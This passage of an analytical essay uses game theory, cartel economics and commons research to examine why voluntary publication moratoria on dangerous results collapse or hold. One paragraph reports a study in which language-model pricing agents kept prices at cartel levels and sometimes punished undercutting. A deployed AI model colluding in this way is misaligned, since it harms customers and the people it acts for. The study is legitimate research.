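# Why voluntary publication moratoria collapse when a single group refuses, and when they survive

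## What a publication moratorium protects, and why one publication can undo it

In the spring of 1939, a group of émigré physicists in New York, led by Leo Szilard, asked colleagues in the United States, Britain, Denmark and France to stop publishing measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Those measurements could help show whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, and the New York group then published its own results.

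Szilard's plan was a publication moratorium, in which research groups continue their experiments but agree not to publish a class of results, for a fixed time or until further notice. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers, laboratories in the four countries would have kept exchanging manuscripts while the journals held back the printed versions. A research pause is more demanding, because the groups agree to stop the work itself. American microbiologists did this in 1974 over recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They called it a moratorium, as do Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), but it suspended research rather than publication. A pause produces few new results to disclose, while under a publication moratorium the laboratories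 keep learning, so more people come to know more that is worth disclosing.

Other practices also keep results out of print. A time-limited embargo has a release date from the start, so a silent group knows how long it must wait to publish. A firm keeps a trade secret for its own profit and has no claim on a rival who finds the same thing. Scientists have long privately held back results until they were ready, so that competitors could not use a hint to reach the next result first. Szilard instead wanted everyone to stay silent for the sake of people outside physics. State classification rests on law, so it binds people who never agreed to it, and a government can prosecute those who talk.

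Real cases mix these forms. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They will not release their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. As in a moratorium, two rivals are withholding the same kind of result, and here a government has a say in what they disclose. In July Anthropic had published two other attacks, which its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes as affecting no system in use. Withholding the December methods mostly protects the time needed to replace the weak cryptography, since the weaknesses lie in the mathematics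 and will remain. The two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to newer standards.

### Four events that look like collapse

When a withheld result appears in print, it is tempting to conclude that somebody broke the agreement. Often nobody did.

A holdout is a group that openly refuses to join. It has made no promise, and the others learn of its refusal before they have given up much. Joliot was a holdout, and according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography, self-censorship "largely collapsed" when he refused.

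A defector, by contrast, joins an agreement or lives under a shared norm and then breaks it. The other parties find out only after a delay, which is short for a journal article but may be very long for a manuscript passed to a friend. Crystallographers, who work out the shapes of molecules, once had an honour system that discouraged them from working on projects they knew a colleague had begun. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that this system broke down as the field grew larger and more competitive.

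Secrets can leak without anyone deciding to publish them. Szilard recalled that he learned of Joliot's secret experiments because a secretary at Columbia University opened someone else's telegram by mistake.

A moratorium can also fail when a group that nobody asked to keep quiet makes the discovery independently. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. Sometimes the discoverers do not know there is anything to hide. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without seeing how their work related to fission.

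It is important to distinguish these cases because they call for different remedies. Persuasion or money might bring in a holdout, monitoring with penalties might deter a defector, and shorter circulation lists reduce leaks. None of these measures affects an independent discoverer, and little except a gatekeeper can stop one. A gatekeeper is a body whose consent is needed to publish or to do the work, such as a journal, a funder or an insurer. Independent discovery is a real risk for the cryptographic findings of 2026. Two companies made them separately within months, and they remind readers in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

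### Priority, and what a silent group gives up

A group that withholds a result risks losing priority, the credit for reporting it first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists' only property right in a result is other scientists' recognition that they produced it. Recognition also brings funding. Joliot's team feared that rivals who published would eclipse them, making it hard to fund the development of industrial nuclear power.

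Hill and Stein, two economists, measured how much researchers lose by coming second. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists must deposit a protein's three-dimensional structure before a journal will publish it. The archive keeps each deposit hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if none does. They looked for cases where two or more teams had independently deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first structure became public, so the losing teams had finished their work without seeing the winner's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, covering 3,279 projects, about 5% of the total.

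The losers, whom scientists call "scooped", did worse, but far from disastrously. Their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most were still published, at a rate only 2.6 percentage points below the winners' 88%. The losing paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer for those early in their careers. The outcome of a race was not entirely random, since winning teams came more often from the top 50 universities, but the estimates barely changed when Hill and Stein controlled for such differences.

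The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey expected much worse. They predicted a citation loss of 59% and put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the data. Only 9% of those invited replied, and anxious scientists may have been more likely to answer. These expectations still matter because a laboratory decides whether to stay silent based on the loss it fears.

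The measured penalty probably understates what a group would lose under a moratorium, because the scooped teams could still publish, while that group would have to stay silent with no set end date. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would send their papers to journals as usual to certify who had come first, but the data suggest that a date stamp protects priority only in part. Every losing team in the sample had deposited a complete, dated result before the winner's became public, and these teams still lost a fifth of their citations. Hill and Stein trace most of the loss to journal placement, and editors at leading journals appear reluctant to take a paper once a rival's is out.

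The pressure to publish is also strongest for the results that matter most to science. Hill and Stein argue in a companion article, *Race to the Bottom*, that the projects with the greatest potential attract the most competitors. According to a summary in Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and did lower-quality work.

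### Two games

Suppose two laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each can publish or withhold it. If its rival publishes, a laboratory that stays silent loses its share of the credit without keeping the result secret. If its rival withholds, a laboratory that publishes gets all the credit. So a laboratory that cares more about the credit than the added danger does better by publishing in either case. The rival reasons the same way, so both publish and end up worse off than if neither had.

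This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none defected. Political theorists have long used the same reasoning to justify the state. In Hobbes's version, as Taylor explains in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, everyone prefers the peace that comes from mutual restraint, but without a state no individual has an incentive to restrain himself. Barrett (1999) applies the game to goods that countries share, where the best joint outcome may not last if each country decides for itself.

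The game changes if each laboratory cares more about the danger than the credit. It will then withhold as long as it expects its rival to withhold, but publish if it expects the rival to publish, because its own silence would achieve nothing. Economists call this an assurance game. It can end with everyone withholding or everyone publishing, depending on what each party believes about the others. The game suits a conditional commitment, which binds a party only while named others also withhold.

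It is hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory that refuses is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a refusal looks the same in both. Joliot's team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which is consistent with an assurance game, but the fear of being eclipsed fits either. The difference matters because a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs, by punishing publication or compensating silence, while in an assurance game credible news that the other laboratories are withholding their results may be enough.

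### Why a single publication is enough

A fishery is a common-pool resource, which means that outsiders are hard to exclude and each catch leaves less for everyone else. If one boat poaches, the others can still catch fish, though somewhat fewer. But once one group publishes a secret, it is no longer secret for any of the groups, and later restraint can't make it secret again.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general form of this contrast in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). In the usual theory of public goods, the amount available to all is the sum of what everyone contributes. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Discovery is close to a best-shot good, since one success is enough for everybody, but keeping the discovery quiet is a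 weakest-link good, since one publication reveals it.

Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in supply is much smaller under the weakest-link rule than for other public goods. Nobody can slack and live off the efforts of the rest, because a slacker lowers the total to his own level and suffers from it himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with human subjects and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts.

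The trouble comes from differences between the parties. In the model that Varian presents in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and receives a value *v*ᵢ if the system holds. Its expected payoff is

P(min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) · *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where P is the probability that the system holds. Effort above the lowest level is wasted. Each party therefore matches the others, up to the level it would choose for itself, and the best outcome they can sustain is the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If all parties are alike, that level is also the best for society, however many of them there are. If their costs differ, every addition risks bringing in somebody for whom effort is dearer than for anyone before, and reliability falls. Worse outcomes can sustain themselves too, right down to no effort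 at all, because nobody gains by exceeding the lowest.

The number of groups that join a moratorium therefore matters less than the commitment of the least committed group, which may be the one with the most credit to gain or the one that thinks the danger most remote. Varian's parties can also vary their effort, whereas a laboratory either publishes a number or doesn't. A single holdout that has the number can eliminate the moratorium's protection by publishing it.

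A single publication usually gives away one result, not the whole subject. Weart stresses that no single discovery showed how to build an atomic bomb. The knowledge came in pieces, and several of them were still unpublished or undiscovered when Joliot refused. One publication ends the secrecy of the rest only if the remaining groups conclude that there is no longer any point in holding back.

### The unilateralist's curse

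A secret can get out even when nobody who holds it cares about credit. Bostrom and colleagues imagine several groups, each of which can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it serves the common good. The groups make honest errors in estimating the step's value. If the step is harmful, the group that takes it will be the one that overestimated its value the most, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the lot. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

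The arithmetic is short. If each of *n* groups independently judges publication right with probability *p*, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one publishes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 41% for five groups and 65% for ten. To keep the risk for ten groups to 10%, each group's chance of making the mistake would have to be about 1%.

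That result holds only if the groups decide independently. Groups that read the same journals and trust the same senior figures tend to err together. If ten groups all reasoned identically, the risk that at least one would publish would stay at 10%, the same as for a single group. But agreement gives no protection when the shared view is wrong. In 1939, Joliot's team, Enrico Fermi in New York and Niels Bohr all thought a bomb was a remote prospect, so publication looked harmless to each of them.

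Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group that could act alone should become less willing to do so. Groups can discuss the decision first, but sharing the data may spread the information in dispute. A group can instead correct its own estimate of the value of acting, because its choice is decisive only when every other group has judged against acting. In their worked example, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. Few people could apply such a calculation to a real decision, so the remaining remedy is to defer to the collective judgement, through a vote or an existing institution, while keeping one's own opinion. Fermi did this in March 1939, when he told Szilard that he would abide by the majority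 even though he thought secrecy was wrong.

The principle's proponents admit that some history counts against it. Much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whose peers would have voted them down, and Daniel Ellsberg would presumably have lost a vote among those able to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique posted on an online forum, bases its argument on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures towards deference were once much stronger. A few famous cases cannot settle the question. But deference seems the better policy, at least for results as dangerous as those of 1939, because a group that wrongly holds back a result can usually still publish it the next year, while publication cannot be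 undone.

Everyone able to act also has to defer to the group's decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations, each capable of altering the world's climate alone. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants a vote too, but will alter the climate whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, partly in fairness to the other four and partly to give it an incentive to defer, but exclusion would not prevent it from acting.

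## Cartel theory: how many members an agreement can lose

Economists who study price-fixing have long had to account for firms that refuse to join. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to sell less in order to raise the price. Every firm in the industry gets the higher price, including those that never joined and still sell as much as they like. Members therefore have a reason to leave, and outsiders have a reason to stay out.

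Cartel members usually can't sue each other for breaking their agreement. Most rich countries now ban price-fixing agreements, and even where these were once legal, firms did not expect courts to enforce them. A cartel lasts only as long as its members find it worthwhile, and so does a voluntary moratorium. Both raise the question of who stays, who leaves and how many departures the remaining members can tolerate. The public interest differs, because customers gain when a cartel collapses.

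### Why some members stay

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and set the price. The others take that price as given and produce as much as pays. An outsider always earns more than a member, because both sell at the same price and only the member holds back. George Stigler, an American economist, had noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950. Someone promoting a merger, he wrote, could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

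It does not follow that every member will leave. A firm that leaves also sells more, which lowers the price for everyone, including itself. Let *M*(*k*) be the profit of each member when the cartel has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) the profit of each outsider. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

*O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

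*M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*).

A stable coalition meets both conditions. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that one always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof uses a simple search that starts with a "cartel" of one firm and adds outsiders one at a time, as long as the next one would gain by joining. After each addition, no member wants to leave, because the firms are identical and the newest member has just gained by joining. The search ends when no outsider wants to join or none is left.

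A stable cartel may be too small to achieve much. In one numerical example, it has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. With ten firms, the example's cost and demand curves imply that the three members raise the price by about 2%. Their profits rise by 2.3% and the outsiders' by 4.7%, while a cartel of all ten would raise everyone's by a third. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel would be stable, because one firm's departure would not change the price. Members stay only because their departure would do noticeable damage, and that damage usually shrinks as the number of parties grows.

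### Why six firms may be too many

A cartel may never form even if it would last once formed. In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), Selten worked out how many firms would join the bargaining over a cartel. Each firm first decides whether to take part, without knowing the others' decisions. Those that take part can agree on sales quotas, and then every firm chooses how much to sell. Selten assumed that no firm can break its quota, so an agreement can fail only because firms stay out of the bargaining.

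With two, three or four firms, all of them take part and a cartel is certain. With five, the chance of a cartel drops to 22%, with six to about 1%, and with ten or more it is below 0.01%. The chance drops suddenly because, with five or more firms, a firm earns more by staying out while all the others collude than by joining them. In Selten's units, a cartel of the whole industry earns 1/4, so each of *n* members receives 1/(4*n*). A firm that stays out earns 1/16, which equals a member's share when there are four firms but exceeds the 1/20 that a member receives when there are five.

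Selten expected other cost and demand curves to move the dividing line away from five firms. The result also depends on firms choosing simultaneously. With five firms, each member of a cartel of four would earn 0.0312, more than the 0.0304 that each firm can expect if they all decide at random whether to join. But the fifth firm would earn 0.0625, and no firm has more reason than any other to accept the lower amount.

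Real firms can talk before they decide, which seems to help. Davies and Olczak (2008) report that prosecuted cartels averaged six members, often of quite different sizes, whereas collusion without an explicit agreement seems to work only between two fairly similar firms. Six is probably not typical, since prosecutors may catch large cartels more easily than small ones, but these cases still show that the "six are many" rule has exceptions.

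### Treaties that no court enforces

Countries that share a polluted sea or a fishery are in much the same position as these firms, because no court can make them sign a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) looked for treaties that countries would keep without an enforcer, and concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

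A chapter published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) illustrates his approach with ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. Without a treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three sign, each signatory gets 4,600 and each of the other seven gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. If all ten cooperated, each would get 20,000, so this stable three-country treaty secures only about 12% of the possible gain.

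In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) later set out a version that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose six labs can each hold back a risky line of work. Each lab that holds back gives every lab, itself included, a safety benefit of 1, but loses 2.5 in business. If *k* labs hold back, each of them gets *k* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

| Labs that restrain themselves | Each restrainer gets | Each other lab gets | All six together get |
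|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 21 |

All six labs would like full restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3.5. But a lab that left the group of six would get 5. A lab that left a group of five would get 4 instead of 2.5, and one that left a group of four would get 3 instead of 1.5.

Departures stop at three members. If one of the three left, the remaining two would get −0.5 each, so they would give up too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because a fourth member would get 1.5, compared with 3 for staying out. Three is therefore the stable number. With payoffs like these, the stable number is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit.

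So an agreement among six labs can lose three members and still deliver half of the total benefit, but it can't lose a fourth. It doesn't matter which labs leave. If one lab will never join, there are still five candidates for the three places. If one of the three members dropped out for good, an outsider would gain by replacing it.

This depends on the last two members being willing to end the moratorium if the third leaves. If they had continued it out of principle, the third lab would have left, because leaving would have given it a payoff of 2. Conditional commitments hold the coalition together in this model, so an unconditional promise of restraint weakens it.

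A lab can also gain by refusing early. If the labs decide one after another, Barrett's reasoning implies that the first three will stay out, knowing that the last three will then find it worthwhile to join. A lab that publicly refuses early may therefore be trying to get others to hold back in its place, and does not necessarily think restraint is pointless.

If the cost of restraint rises from 2.5 to 5.5, restraint is worthwhile only when all six labs take part, so all six join and none leaves. But each now gains only 0.5. Barrett shows that, in his model, a large group can sustain full cooperation only when it has little to gain from it. In one of his examples, 150 countries all cooperate. Each country's contribution costs it 149 and benefits every country by 1, so each has a net gain of 1. The number three recurs in these examples because of the payoffs the economists chose.

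### A secret has no stable minority

In the six-lab example, three labs that hold back do half as much good as six. This is a reasonable model of a research pause if each lab that stops work reduces the danger a little. It fits secrecy poorly, because secrecy is a weakest-link good, meaning that a single lab can end it by publishing.

Suppose several labs have the same dangerous result. If all of them stay silent, each gets a payoff of 5. A lab that publishes alone gets 2, since it wins the credit but faces the danger. A lab that stays silent while another publishes gets −2. A lab that publishes when another does too gets 0.

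Let *q* be the chance that all the other labs stay silent. Silence is then worth 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) and publishing is worth 2*q*. Silence pays if

5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) ≥ 2*q*, that is, if *q* ≥ 0.4.

The 40% threshold applies to the chance that all the other labs stay silent, so the trust required in each one rises with the number of labs. If a lab trusts each rival to stay silent with probability *p*, and the rivals decide independently, *q* is *p* raised to the power of the number of rivals. *p* has to be at least 0.74 with four labs, 0.83 with six, and 0.91 with eleven. If each lab gave every rival a 90% chance of staying silent, nine labs could keep a secret, but adding a tenth would make publishing the better choice for all of them.

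The required trust also depends on how much a silent lab loses when another lab publishes. If journals and funders could cut that loss from 2 to 1, the threshold for *q* would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and each of six labs would need a trust level of 0.76 in each of the others, down from 0.83. Labs act on the loss they expect, so scientists who overestimate it, as Hill and Stein's structural biologists did, will demand more trust than they need.

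Suppose one lab that has the result announces that it will publish. For every other lab, *q* is then zero, so silence is worth −2 and publishing is worth 0. Even a lab that would have preferred permanent silence now publishes. Unlike the labs in the earlier example, the willing labs can't form a smaller coalition.

A refusal does less harm if the refuser does not have the result yet. Suppose there are six labs, and the refuser has a 50% chance of finding and publishing the result while the moratorium lasts. Staying silent can still be the best choice for the other five, but each must be about 95% confident that each of its four willing rivals will stay silent too. If the refuser's chance is above 60%, publishing is the better choice even for labs that trust each other completely. A moratorium can therefore survive a refuser that is well behind, at least until the refuser catches up.

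### Punishing a breach

So far each party has chosen once. Firms in a cartel set prices again and again, so they can punish a member that cheats. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, set out the standard calculation. Let *n* firms share a monopoly profit equally in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a permanent price war leaves everyone with nothing. Write *δ* for what a firm thinks a dollar in the next period is worth today. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) of a period's monopoly profit, and cheating is worth 1. The firm therefore keeps to the agreement if

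*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a *δ* of 0.5, four need 0.75 and six need 0.83. As the number of firms grows, each has a smaller share to lose, while the whole market remains there to be taken. (These figures are close to the levels of trust in the previous example, but only by coincidence.)

The calculation assumes that the other firms notice immediately. Stigler argued in 1964 that they often would not, because a firm can offer its customers secret discounts, so he expected most cartels to break down. The condition therefore depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery. If a cheat captures the whole market for *L* periods before the others respond, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*) to the power 1/*L*. For six firms and a lag of four periods, the required *δ* rises from 0.83 to 0.96.

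Edward Green and Robert Porter gave a more hopeful account in 1984. In their model, as Levenstein and Suslow summarise it, firms can't observe each other's output, so when the price falls they don't know whether somebody has cheated or customers are buying less. They start a temporary price war in either case, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored such falls. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody has cheated, and the cartel survives them. An observer who saw only the low prices would wrongly conclude that the cartel had collapsed.

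At least one firm clearly kept to an agreement only while its partners could retaliate. The Dow Chemical Company had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow by selling in its markets, and Dow began exporting to the regions it had promised to avoid.

Little of this cartel theory applies to an agreement to keep a result secret. Firms can end a price war by raising their prices and then share the profits again, but labs can't make a published result secret again. If a second lab retaliates by publishing the same result, the first loses no further secrecy. Retaliating by mistake also does far more damage. Firms that start a price war over a false alarm lose some months of profit, while labs that publish because they wrongly suspect a breach reveal the secret themselves.

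Labs can retaliate in other ways, for example by no longer sharing manuscripts with the lab that broke the moratorium, or by publishing another result that lab wanted withheld. Such threats work only while the labs still have results to share or withhold, so they are weakest for the last and most important result.

Barrett points out that harsh threats have another weakness, which is that the parties may prefer renegotiating to carrying them out. In the earlier example, suppose six labs agree that if one breaks the agreement, the other five will abandon restraint permanently. If one does, the five can get 2.5 each by continuing without it, or nothing by punishing it. They will want to renegotiate, and any lab thinking of leaving can foresee this. Barrett proves that where parties can renegotiate, a group can sustain full restraint only if it is small enough to prefer carrying out the punishment.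 With these payoffs, the largest such group again has three members. Game theorists had shown that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size, but they had assumed that nobody renegotiates after a breach.

It is also hard to tell from good behaviour alone whether anyone would punish a breach. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this in a simulated market where software agents built on small language models set prices. They copied the market partway through a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and watched its rival. Some pairs of agents had kept prices at cartel level, but when one undercut, the other did nothing, so cheating would have been profitable. Other pairs earned the same profits and did respond, at least to large cuts. The models were small and the market artificial, but the same ambiguity arises when several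 labs have been silent for a year, since each may have had its own reasons and nobody knows what would follow a breach.

### How long real cartels last

Stigler expected cartels to fail, and later theorists showed how they might survive. In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, with about five years typical. Many cartels ended within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. In nineteen industries that researchers had studied in depth, the average was 14 years and the median six.

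These figures may not represent all cartels, because prosecutors chose many of the cases and nobody knows how long undetected cartels last. Historians tend to choose long-lived or eventful cartels, so the median of six years is a better guide than the average of 14.

One of the short-lived cartels, among producers of aluminium phosphide, resembles the events of 1939. The producers began to fix prices in January 1990. One of the major producers refused to cooperate in raising them, and the conspiracy was over by November.

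Cartel theory is mostly about secret cheating, but in the detailed case studies cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels. The arrival of new firms ended more than a third, failure to agree on terms, such as how to divide the market, ended about a quarter, and war and legal action ended roughly another quarter. In larger samples, "cheating and disagreement" ended between 24% and 59% of cartels, but that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares, and the case studies suggest that the quarrels matter more.

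If moratoria resemble cartels in this respect, their organisers should worry less about members who secretly cheat than about newcomers who never agreed to take part. A high price attracts new firms, and an unclaimed discovery probably attracts researchers in a similar way. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices during the nineteenth century, using every legal and illegal method they could think of, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy for others to start making salt.

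The cartels that lasted put much of their effort into monitoring and compensation. Some sold everything through a joint agency so that no member could offer secret discounts. In the 1990s, citric acid makers exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy acid the following year from one that had sold less. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a negotiated payment. Practice also helped. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years.

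Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, later tested some of these patterns statistically on recent international cartels. Cartels that planned how to compensate members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels", they conclude. Retaliation may be as much a symptom of failure as a cause, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish. Even so, the finding fits badly with the idea that price wars keep cartels stable. The results also suggest that paying labs for what they lose by not publishing could achieve more than threatening them.

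### Minimum participation and the swing producer

The founders of an agreement can protect its first members with a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until a stated number have joined. In the example of six labs that can hold back risky work, a lab loses more than it gains by restraining itself when fewer than three have signed. A clause set at three means that no lab has to do so. Most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires. Barrett infers that such clauses mainly help countries coordinate and do less to deter free riders.

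Setting the number higher, so that the clause required all six labs, would be hard to make believable. If the labs kept to the clause, a refuser would get nothing instead of 3.5, so every lab would have a reason to sign. But if one refused anyway, the other five could still gain 2.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would want to rewrite the clause, and the refuser would then collect 5.

The demand is credible when the agreement protects a secret. If one lab that has the result insists on publishing it, the others have no reason to go ahead without that lab, because each would lose 2 by staying silent and protect nothing. The clause then keeps the willing labs from staying silent for nothing, since no lab has to stay silent until all have agreed. But it also gives every lab with the result a veto.

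Penalties on outsiders can give a holdout a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riders. In the six-lab example, a lab gives up 2.5 by showing restraint and gets 1 back, so a penalty above 1.5 on outsiders would make joining worthwhile whatever the others did. The members must be willing to impose the penalty, though, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Rich countries also had an unusually strong interest in protecting the ozone layer, because the benefits were so large compared with the cost that each would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country had.

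A single large member can sometimes hold a cartel together by adjusting its output. Economists call it a swing producer, and the usual example is Saudi Arabia in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. When demand is weak, a low-cost producer can cut its sales to keep the price up and less efficient members in business. It can offset extra sales by outsiders in the same way, if it is large enough and willing to bear the loss. The other members then depend on it, and they may be too small to discipline it if it changes its mind.

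A lab with an unusually strong interest in safety could play this part in a research pause. If one of the six labs valued each act of restraint at 3 instead of 1, it would gain by holding back even if no other lab did. But a lab can't compensate for another's publication by keeping more of its own results secret.

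## Studies of shared resources: what keeps users within their limits

A family that shares a pasture with its neighbours faces much the same temptation as a firm in a cartel, because it keeps all the milk from an extra cow while everyone bears the loss of grass. Yet some villages have limited their own grazing for centuries without state control or private ownership. Many scholars concluded that only one of these could save a pasture open to all, after the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders would inevitably ruin it.

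The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined several such communities in *Governing the Commons*. They shared mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of their institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000, though users had changed particular rules over time. Most users kept to the rules even though fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker stood to gain. A farmer who stole water in a dry season, for example, might save a whole crop.

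Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, shows how this can work. Its residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their common land, and a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Checking took little extra work, because someone already had to count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he had a personal reason to look for them. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider the right to use the common pasture, and the existing members decided whether to admit him.

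### What long-lived commons have in common

Ostrom at first hoped to find specific rules that successful communities share. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she recounts that she gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team had counted 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who may use a resource. She then looked for broader features that the lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight "design principles".

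Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies to see how well they supported the principles. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each community had succeeded and which principles it had followed. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. The totals below vary because many case studies don't mention every principle.

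| Principle, in plain words | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Those who put in more get more out | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
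| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties start low and rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The state lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Local bodies fit into larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

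Clear boundaries and recognition by the state deal mainly with outsiders. Boundaries establish that a newcomer has no right to the resource, and recognition keeps him from getting officials to overrule the users. Monitoring and graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start low and rise with repeated or serious offences, deal with members who break the rules. In the table, successful and unsuccessful communities differ most in who does the monitoring and whether users get a fair return for what they put in. They differ less in their use of graduated sanctions, which four of the 17 successful communities did without. Some critics argue that a close-knit community doesn't need them. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

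These counts support Ostrom, but they can't show that the principles caused the successes. Researchers did not choose their cases at random, and Cox and colleagues relied on each study's own account of what had happened. Outcomes can also affect which practices users adopt. A statistical study of 95 village forests in India, which they discuss, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is deteriorating. The same difficulty arises with the cartels Levenstein and Suslow describe that had to punish their members.

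Mild penalties seem typical. Cartel theory often relies on the threat that one breach will end cooperation for good, which economists call a "grim trigger". Ostrom's team coded 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers and found none that used it.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Many things vary at once in the field, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) turned to experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to Hobbes, who thought that promises were only words without a sword behind them. They wanted to know what promises and penalties could achieve, separately and together.

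Eight players each received tokens in every round and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. The more the group put into the resource, the less each token earned there. The group earned most if its members put in 36 tokens between them. But players who cared only about their own earnings would be expected to put in eight each, or 64 in all. The resource's yield followed a quadratic curve, so if *X* is the total put in, the group's gain over using only the safe investment is proportional to

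*X*(72 − *X*).

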